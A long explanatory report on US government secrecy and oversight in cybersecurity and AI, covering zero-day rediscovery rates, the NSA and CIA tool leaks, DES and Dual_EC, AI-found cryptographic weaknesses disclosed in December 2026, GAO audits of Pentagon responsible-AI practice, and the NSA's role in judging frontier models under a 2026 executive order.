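In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published the first large study of how often outsiders find software flaws that someone is keeping secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that develops exploits. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock.

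People who favour keeping some flaws secret cited the 5.7%. They argued that if a rival probably doesn't know about a flaw, disclosing it gives up an intelligence source to protect users from an unlikely attack. Ablon and Bogart thought stockpiling could be a reasonable choice for a government. Critics argued that the 6.9 years meant users could remain exposed for most of a computer's working life. They also pointed out that RAND could count only published rediscoveries. If a Chinese agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, the study would have counted the flaw as still secret.

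A few months later, *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated that others rediscover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, based on reports of more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and phone software. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from differences in their samples. People who build exploits for governments prefer obscure flaws that will last, while researchers who report bugs for a reward often search the same places.

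The difference matters more the longer an agency waits. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

That comes to about 25% over five years at RAND's rate and between 56% and 67% at the higher one. RAND's data look more like an intelligence agency's collection, so the lower figure is the better starting point, but it is a minimum because it excludes rediscoveries nobody announced. Both estimates predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws, which have probably made rediscovery faster.

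### The NSA's tools and what others did with them

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools online. On 14 April 2017 it released one called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. They also said the agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, a month before the release, but many organisations had not installed it.

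On 12 May hackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later identified the hackers as North Korean. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts and forced the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

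The next month Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which wiped computers but was disguised as ransomware. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used two of the stolen NSA tools, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and could use them to spread to patched machines. Some of the damage would therefore have happened without the leak.

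Nobody has published an inquiry into how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, and prosecutors have never charged anyone with leaking them. Two cases from the same period show how the tools could have got out. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, took classified material home for years and kept it on a computer that foreign hackers may have been able to access. Harold Martin, a contractor, filled his house, shed and car with secret files over about two decades. Both went to prison for keeping the material, and the government did not prove that either had passed it on.

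In August 2016, the month the Shadow Brokers appeared, the Defense Department's inspector general reported on the security measures that the NSA had promised after Snowden's disclosures. According to the audit, which The New York Times obtained in 2017, the agency had carried out some of them. But it had not consistently locked its server racks, and it had barely reduced the number of people who could download top-secret data. These are ordinary precautions, and the agency had had three years since the disclosures to take them.

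An agency partly reveals a hacking tool whenever it uses one, so storing the tools more securely would not have removed the whole risk. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec thought the group had most likely copied them after observing an NSA attack.

### The CIA's loss

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began releasing stolen files on the CIA's hacking tools. An internal CIA task force reported on the theft that October, and part of its report became public in 2020, after prosecutors had used it at a trial. The task force called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history, but could only say that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

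The task force judged security at the unit that built the tools to be "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, the unit had no effective controls on portable drives, and any user of the system could reach most of the sensitive tools. The task force said this happened because the unit had put building weapons ahead of protecting its own systems. NASA had similarly put the shuttle's schedule ahead of studying ambiguous faults, but the CIA, which specialises in stealing secrets, knew what a thief would look for.

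The theft happened in the spring of 2016, and the CIA didn't notice it for almost a year. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. Agencies seldom criticize themselves this harshly, and such a damaging admission is more credible than reassurance would be. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer with a grudge against his managers, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes. Schulte had passed the CIA's vetting, as Aldrich Ames had.

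When Senator Wyden released the report, he noted that Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity directives that bind most civilian departments because it assumed the agencies would do better on their own.

Theft can also expose more flaws at once than rediscovery does. At RAND's rate, other people would find about six of an agency's 100 secret flaws each year, and the agency could warn the makers one at a time. A thief can take all 100 in an afternoon. A review that considers each flaw separately will miss the risk of losing them all together.

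### DES and Dual_EC

Encryption standards affect more people than any single hacking tool, because one standard may protect most of the world's bank transfers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, sets these standards for civilian use. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which employs far more cryptographers.

In the 1970s NIST's predecessor adopted a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The NSA had influenced the design, and critics suspected the agency of hiding a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the suspect tables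 to withstand it. They kept the method secret after talking to the NSA, which also knew about it.

The critics were right about the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. A cipher with a key of k bits has 2^k possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A declassified internal NSA history records that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same rate, a 48-bit key would have taken about 13 minutes and a 64-bit key more than a year and a half. The NSA had made DES strong against clever attacks but left it vulnerable to anyone who could afford enough hardware to try every key. In the 1970s, hardly anyone except the NSA could.

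Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys, is harder to excuse. NIST adopted it in 2006 with the NSA's backing. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the standard's constants could also hold a secret that made its output predictable. The NSA had supplied those constants. According to emails released later, a NIST scientist asked about their origin in 2004 and learned that the NSA had ruled out generating them more openly.

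Files leaked by Snowden and reported in 2013 described an NSA programme to covertly influence commercial encryption, and the press linked it to Dual_EC. NIST then told people to stop using Dual_EC. The NSA has never admitted planting a trapdoor, and nobody has published the secret number that would prove it. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, conceded in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for Dual_EC after 2007 was "regrettable". Deliberate weakening is still the most likely explanation, because an innocent designer would have had no reason to refuse openly generated constants.

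Others besides the United States could exploit the weakness. In 2012 someone broke into the code of Juniper, whose firewalls used Dual_EC, and replaced one constant with another, which probably let the intruder read protected traffic. Juniper found the change in 2015. NSA officials told Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but according to his office, the agency later said it could not find the document.

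NIST asked a panel of outside experts to examine its dealings with the NSA. In 2014 the panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep better public records and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST revised its procedures in 2016 and promised to disclose when NSA staff contribute to a standard. It continued to consult the NSA, which the law requires and which had helped to protect DES. Also in 2016, NIST began an open international competition for its next generation of standards, and outside researchers publicly broke several candidates.

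### December 2026

Those newer standards are "post-quantum", meaning they should withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break much of today's encryption. NSA (2026) had already announced measures to speed up adoption of the standards under a presidential order. Two American AI companies then found problems that were urgent even without quantum computers.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and they plan to move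 their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The companies had good reasons for caution. A browser's maker can patch a flaw within days, but replacing an encryption standard means changing millions of systems, some of them in hardware that nobody can update. Publishing the method first would help attackers until the replacement was complete. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum standard that no system in use depended on.

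The government commented on 2 December, three days before the companies did. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their change immediately, and described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A danger can be serious without being immediate, so the two messages are compatible, but they left readers unsure how worried to be. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

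NIST (2026) followed on 3 December with a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian complains that NIST named no affected algorithm and seemed to be assessing Anthropic's published research instead of the secret findings. He thinks NIST should speak for the government on the subject instead of the NSA, partly because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. Meanwhile, cryptographers were inferring what they could from which methods the NSA told people to remove.

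The NSA has also tried to control the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any future work to a small team that coordinates with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December. Two days later, according to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported that the work had already stopped and that the NSA had proposed security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at their findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA already had a formal role in assessing private AI models, but a quiet request to stop research comes with no published rules and no obvious right of appeal.

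A first look could help defenders by warning them of a weakness before criminals learned of it. It would also give the government's codebreakers a period in which they knew of the weakness and most of the people exposed to it did not. Because only people with access to classified files can check, the public has to trust that the NSA would use that period for protection and that it did not find these weaknesses years ago and keep them secret. The agency could have done so because, as the two companies point out, the weaknesses have always existed.

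The NSA's advice is some evidence of good faith. If foreign governments follow it, the NSA will lose access to their messages too, so an agency that cared only about eavesdropping would have kept quiet. But the companies had discovered the weaknesses independently of each other, and others might soon do the same, so the NSA had less to lose by warning people. It also keeps whatever traffic it has already recorded, as do its rivals, and it warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later.

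The recommended replacements require less trust because cryptographers around the world have spent years trying to break them and can keep trying. The rest may take much longer to check. The public waited about twenty years to learn why DES had resisted the secret attack. Dual_EC was already under suspicion, but it took seven years for evidence to emerge that made people generally disbelieve the NSA's account. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their findings.

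## Audits of how security agencies use AI

Security agencies also use AI to find objects in drone footage, identify targets and write documents. Auditors have begun to check whether the agencies follow their own rules for using it safely. The fullest public account is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report on the Defense Department.

### The Defense Department's rules

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means roughly that people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off. A May 2021 memo added six tenets of "Responsible AI", on topics such as oversight, staff training and the formal requirements a system must meet. A 2022 plan broke the tenets into 64 tasks and assigned them to particular offices.

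The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work, while the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of it. The office must also speed up the adoption of AI, so it promotes the technology it oversees, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. The department sees no conflict between these roles, because troops will adopt a system sooner if they trust it. This reasoning holds when troops are wary of a system, but when they already want it, careful testing only delays its adoption.

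The tenets are also weaker than they sound. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo rather than a formal department instruction.

### GAO's survey

GAO read the Pentagon's documents, interviewed officials and surveyed ten of its components about one AI use each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies.

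| Finding | Components, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in written guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had set up oversight activities in written guidance, or begun to | 7 |
| Would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified risks in operation | 6 |
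| Had no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |

Requirements are the formal list of what a system must do, and both its builders and its testers work from them. If none of them reflects the tenets, a contractor can meet every requirement and still neglect the tenets. The four systems may nevertheless be safe, and Czyz noted that some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

The six components that had identified risks are probably less of a concern than the four that had not. Any system in military use carries some risk, so those four either had no system in use yet or had not looked hard enough. The three "don't know" answers are more troubling, because a system that worked in testing can fail when the enemy changes its camouflage, and someone has to be monitoring the system to notice.

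Defense officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that the ten cases it reviewed cannot represent them all. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. The department's components also reported on themselves. They had little reason to invent shortcomings, so the problems they admitted are more credible than anything reassuring they said.

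In its written comments, the Marine Corps reported that the department's tools for checking AI were not available on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive systems presumably run. The Air Force complained in its comments that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. A buyer without that information depends on the supplier's safety practice as well as its own.

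### The office in charge

In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI work, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, or one for every 126 reported uses of AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department's components are supposed to do the detailed work, but several told GAO that they needed more expert help.

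The Defense Department set up a working council in 2021 so that its components could discuss common problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that gap, four components ran into difficulties that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

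In April 2026, the office's own records showed that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. Earlier deadlines had also slipped. The DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance found that the directive defining the office's powers, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials said that the directive needed agreement from across the department and that the office that publishes policy was short of staff. The delay left people unsure what the AI office was responsible for.

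The directive has since come out, and GAO closed one of its older recommendations after the AI office created a process for reviewing its strategy every year. But GAO had also asked the department for a timeline for defining who belongs to its AI workforce, and its recommendations on that workforce were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. So the department eventually produces the documents that auditors ask for, but it is slower to hire and organise the staff who would put them into practice.

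The AI office also lost standing in August 2025, when the department placed it under the undersecretary for research and engineering. It had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the office's predecessor, thought the force would take the move as a sign that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that it would bring research and deployment closer together. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, had earlier reported to the same undersecretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this reduced its influence. Congress later ordered it to report directly to the secretary.

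In an email, the department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out.

### The January 2026 strategy

GAO ran its survey from June to August 2025, so the answers describe practice before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the department's priorities. In a strategy issued on 9 January 2026 under the Defense Department's second name (Department of War, 2026), he wrote "Speed wins" and told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

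Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He named testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring rules. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2021 tenets are not in a statute, so the board could presumably waive them. The AI office must measure how quickly the main projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. The unclassified text does not call for a similar count of errors or accidents.

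The strategy gives speed the same priority across its projects, which range from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents that help plan and carry out strikes. But a program that drafts travel claims needs less scrutiny than one that recommends targets. Delay can kill soldiers, since troops go without a tool for detecting hostile drones while committees consider it, but Hegseth gave no evidence that speed is the smaller risk in every case.

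He also redefined responsible AI. The department must avoid models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and must use models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, a demand at the centre of the department's dispute with Anthropic. Much of the new definition restrains the department's suppliers, unlike the 2020 principles, which restrained the department itself.

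The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that a company should not be able to withdraw a tool mid-operation. However, suppliers' limits were one of the few outside checks on how the Pentagon used AI. Relying on the law alone leaves it wide discretion, since few statutes deal specifically with military AI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's new AI strategy never mentions ethical use. The strategy also doesn't expressly cancel the Pentagon's older preference for human control over autonomous weapons, so commanders may disagree about how far that preference still applies.

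### What documents reveal about operation

GAO's findings are mostly about documents, posts and meetings. Such an audit is better at exposing neglect than at confirming safety. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of an agency's AI systems are safe, and that 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones have a written monitoring plan. A system with a plan would then have a 58% chance of being safe, only slightly above the original 50%, while a system without one would have a 14% chance. A missing plan is therefore much more informative than an existing one, unless the project is too new to be expected to have one.

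Safety documents can be wrong, as when Dugway had a "death certificate" for every batch of anthrax it shipped but many of the batches were alive. Documents may also become weaker evidence now that AI can write them. In 2026, a Pentagon official said he had asked a short-staffed team to generate a report to Congress with the department's own AI tool. A week later, according to Fortune (2026), the team called it "the best report we've written in the past five years". That may be true, but readers can no longer assume that a thorough safety plan means somebody spent time thinking about the system.

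Auditors learn more when they study one system closely. GAO did this at the Department of Homeland Security with a tool that looks for personal information in cybersecurity data. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the department had fully followed four of eleven recommended practices and partly followed five. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable, which could cause the tool to miss personal information.

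A direct test would be better still. A tester could give a target-recognition system a thousand images with known contents, count its mistakes, and repeat the test with images taken in bad weather. The tester would also have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model, which could happen every few weeks under the new strategy.

### Fewer weapons testers

The Pentagon has an office for this kind of checking, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of weapons in realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and a new anti-aircraft gun had embarrassed the Army in tests.

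In May 2025 Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support. According to Military Times (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of Hegseth's reorganisation of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some left the list because they had finished testing or the services had cancelled them. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. Staff told GAO that they now had to cover unfamiliar kinds of weapon, and that for about two months they could not reach the contractor-run central store of test data. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field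 weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also eliminated the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space weapons grew faster than most of the office.

The cuts streamlined some of the office's work, and GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller office will also find fewer faults. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, reports that the list of programmes due for operational testing no longer includes the Army's new standard rifle, the first completely new one since the M16 family.

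Many new AI systems will probably arrive through fast-track routes, where the office oversees few programmes. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on the main route, and its staff feared that the services were using such routes to avoid the tests the law requires.

The public can also see less of what the testers find. Two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They argue that Congress always intended the reports to be public. They also ask what analysis supported the original cuts, since the department had missed a deadline to report to Congress on their effects.

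### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have neglected many of the same tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) looked at 23 of them, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use, and two listed systems that were not AI. Ten agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By the summer of 2024 it had closed several of those addressed to the government's budget and workforce offices, but many of the others were still open.

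*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by the Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, had reached a bleaker result using only public information. It examined 45 requirements from two presidential orders and a law, and could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of them. The true share may be higher, because agencies may have done the work without publishing it. But Congress and the public could not tell whether most of the requirements had had any effect.

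Secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason the Defense Department misses deadlines and keeps poor lists of its AI systems, since civilian agencies with little to hide do the same. A shortage of specialists and a lack of penalties seem more likely. Under the compliance model, we would expect these failures because nobody fines an agency for an incomplete list.

Secrecy has more effect on whether outsiders can find the gaps. Civilian agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in 2025. The count of 378 for the department came from officials, and outsiders cannot check it against a public list.

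Agencies also lose knowledge for reasons unrelated to classification. In April 2026 GAO reported that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration did not require staff to record what they learned from purchasing AI. In one case, according to Biometric Update, disaster officials told a supplier that its model had trouble telling types of home apart, but they kept no record of this feedback for other buyers. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

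### The 2024 memorandum and the intelligence agencies

The civilian rules do not cover national security systems. In October 2024 President Biden issued a separate memorandum for those systems, with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing people from the process of deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, the framework required testing and risk assessments, though an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. Each agency also had to list its high-impact uses every year.

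President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and the White House budget office then issued new memoranda aimed at faster adoption, according to GAO. The revocation did not extend to the national security memorandum, but Trump also ordered a review of everything officials had done under the revoked order, which had called for that memorandum. A year later, Hegseth's strategy set new priorities for the Pentagon, the largest national security department, without mentioning the memorandum. The yearly lists were meant for the president's national security adviser, so the public has no easy way to check whether agencies compiled them.

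The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, were the two intelligence agencies in GAO's 2025 survey. Both are part of the Defense Department. The Director of National Intelligence's 2011 rules keep GAO from most audits of intelligence agencies' collection and analysis, where their AI is likely to matter most. The CIA's inspector general can examine AI used in this work but does not have to publish the results.

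Outsiders might learn the most about surveillance, because the agencies already log most searches and report breaches to a court. But an AI assistant that summarises everything a person has written could leave the same gap in those records as the FBI's unlogged filter, unless its designers make it log each request.

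## Security agencies as judges of private AI models

The NSA uses AI and now also judges models built by private companies. President Trump gave it that job on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. By then some models had become very good at hacking. Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could repair them. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so they could start repairing the flaws. Trump's order makes a similar arrangement government policy.

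### The order, clause by clause

Section 1 commits the government to promoting AI without "overly burdensome regulation" while guarding against new security risks. Section 2 is mostly about defence. Officials had 30 days for most of its tasks, such as protecting government networks and helping rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools. The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

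The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had until 1 August to carry out section 3, which covers how models are judged. Section 3(a) required them to build a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack, and to choose a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

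Section 3(b) called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order does not specify how long they have it before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to several banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

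Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. This protection is narrow because section 5 preserves any powers that other laws give to departments. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

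An earlier draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition. Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, the testers must finish in the time companies would have spent on final preparations, and a serious problem found on day 29 would leave almost no time to act.

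### What outsiders have learned since

The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmark and threshold were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Smaller developers may therefore know less about the rules than these three. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

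The NSA wants more than the order promises it. That summer its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name any companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it against classified networks.

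The White House has told developers that the programme excludes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap, because nobody can recall such a model after its release and users can remove its safeguards. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's complaint that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without congressional oversight. The White House science office produced 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework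 has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out.

The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. Officials replied on 30 October that they had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. They refused despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

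| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

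The messages listed in this index name partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", and they begin five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government apparently helped decide who could have at least one model before finishing its own rules.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework are also puzzling, because the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow even after someone requests the document. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

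Allen argues that the scheme has no legal authority at all, which is probably too strong. An agency hardly needs a statute to accept a model a company offers it, but it would need one to stop a company from choosing its own customers. The only record officials identified on legal authority was the draft order.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, had been publishing its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining the unit in. In a 26 June letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Budd, 2026).

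He asked the officials to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's findings had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He is hard to dismiss as a partisan critic because he belongs to the president's party and supports a role for the NSA. However, he relied on press reports of the instruction.

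Because of the halt, outsiders lose one of the few ways to compare the NSA's judgement with that of another government tester. With CAISI's results, they could ask why the NSA had labelled a model dangerous if CAISI had found it poor at hacking. The order gives CAISI no named role, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through CAISI's parent body, NIST.

### Why the NSA might be the right judge

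The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff know which methods work against real defences. Many public hacking tests are self-contained puzzles, and a model that solves them may fail against a network whose owners are watching for intruders. The NSA may also know from intercepted messages that a foreign service is trying to attack a certain type of power-grid controller. It could then test whether a new model would help with such an attack. A civilian agency could get this intelligence from the NSA, but it would need cleared staff and would get it later.

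There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. The most realistic tasks would use unpatched flaws, which are dangerous to publish. Published tasks also tend to end up in the text that companies use to train later models, which can then score well from memory rather than skill.

These reasons do not apply to the whole framework. A hacker would gain little from knowing how a company applies to join, what the government may do with the model during the 30 days, or how officials choose the partners. Officials could presumably publish seven pages on such matters with a few lines removed.

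Companies can benefit as well. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that developers who engage early may influence the choice of partners and build credibility with national security agencies. Developers also get free testing from highly skilled testers.

### Labels, interests and weak partners

Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer takes part, and the order provides no appeal. A company might still sue under general administrative law, but it would be disputing the result of a test it could not see.

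Chance alone could produce wrong labels. On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 equally hard, independent hacking tasks with a threshold of 60, a model that solves 55% of such tasks on average would still score 60 or more in about 18% of runs. Averaging three runs would cut that to about 5%. A developer could ask for more runs if it knew this, but not if it knew only that its model had passed. The opposite error is worse for safety, because the government might then not ask for early access to a dangerous model. A model that solves 65% of the tasks on average would fall short of the threshold in about one in eight single runs.

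The NSA also wants these models for its own work. A second presidential directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. According to New York Times reporting that Defense One summarises, by August the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

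Each label lets the government request up to a month with a powerful hacking tool before the company's other partners get it. The NSA, which both protects computers and breaks into them, therefore has a reason to set the threshold low. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during that month, but officials have not published them, and the order's text does not restrict the government to testing. There is no public evidence that the NSA has chosen the threshold for its own convenience. It also has reason to show restraint, because companies that feel exploited can leave the programme.

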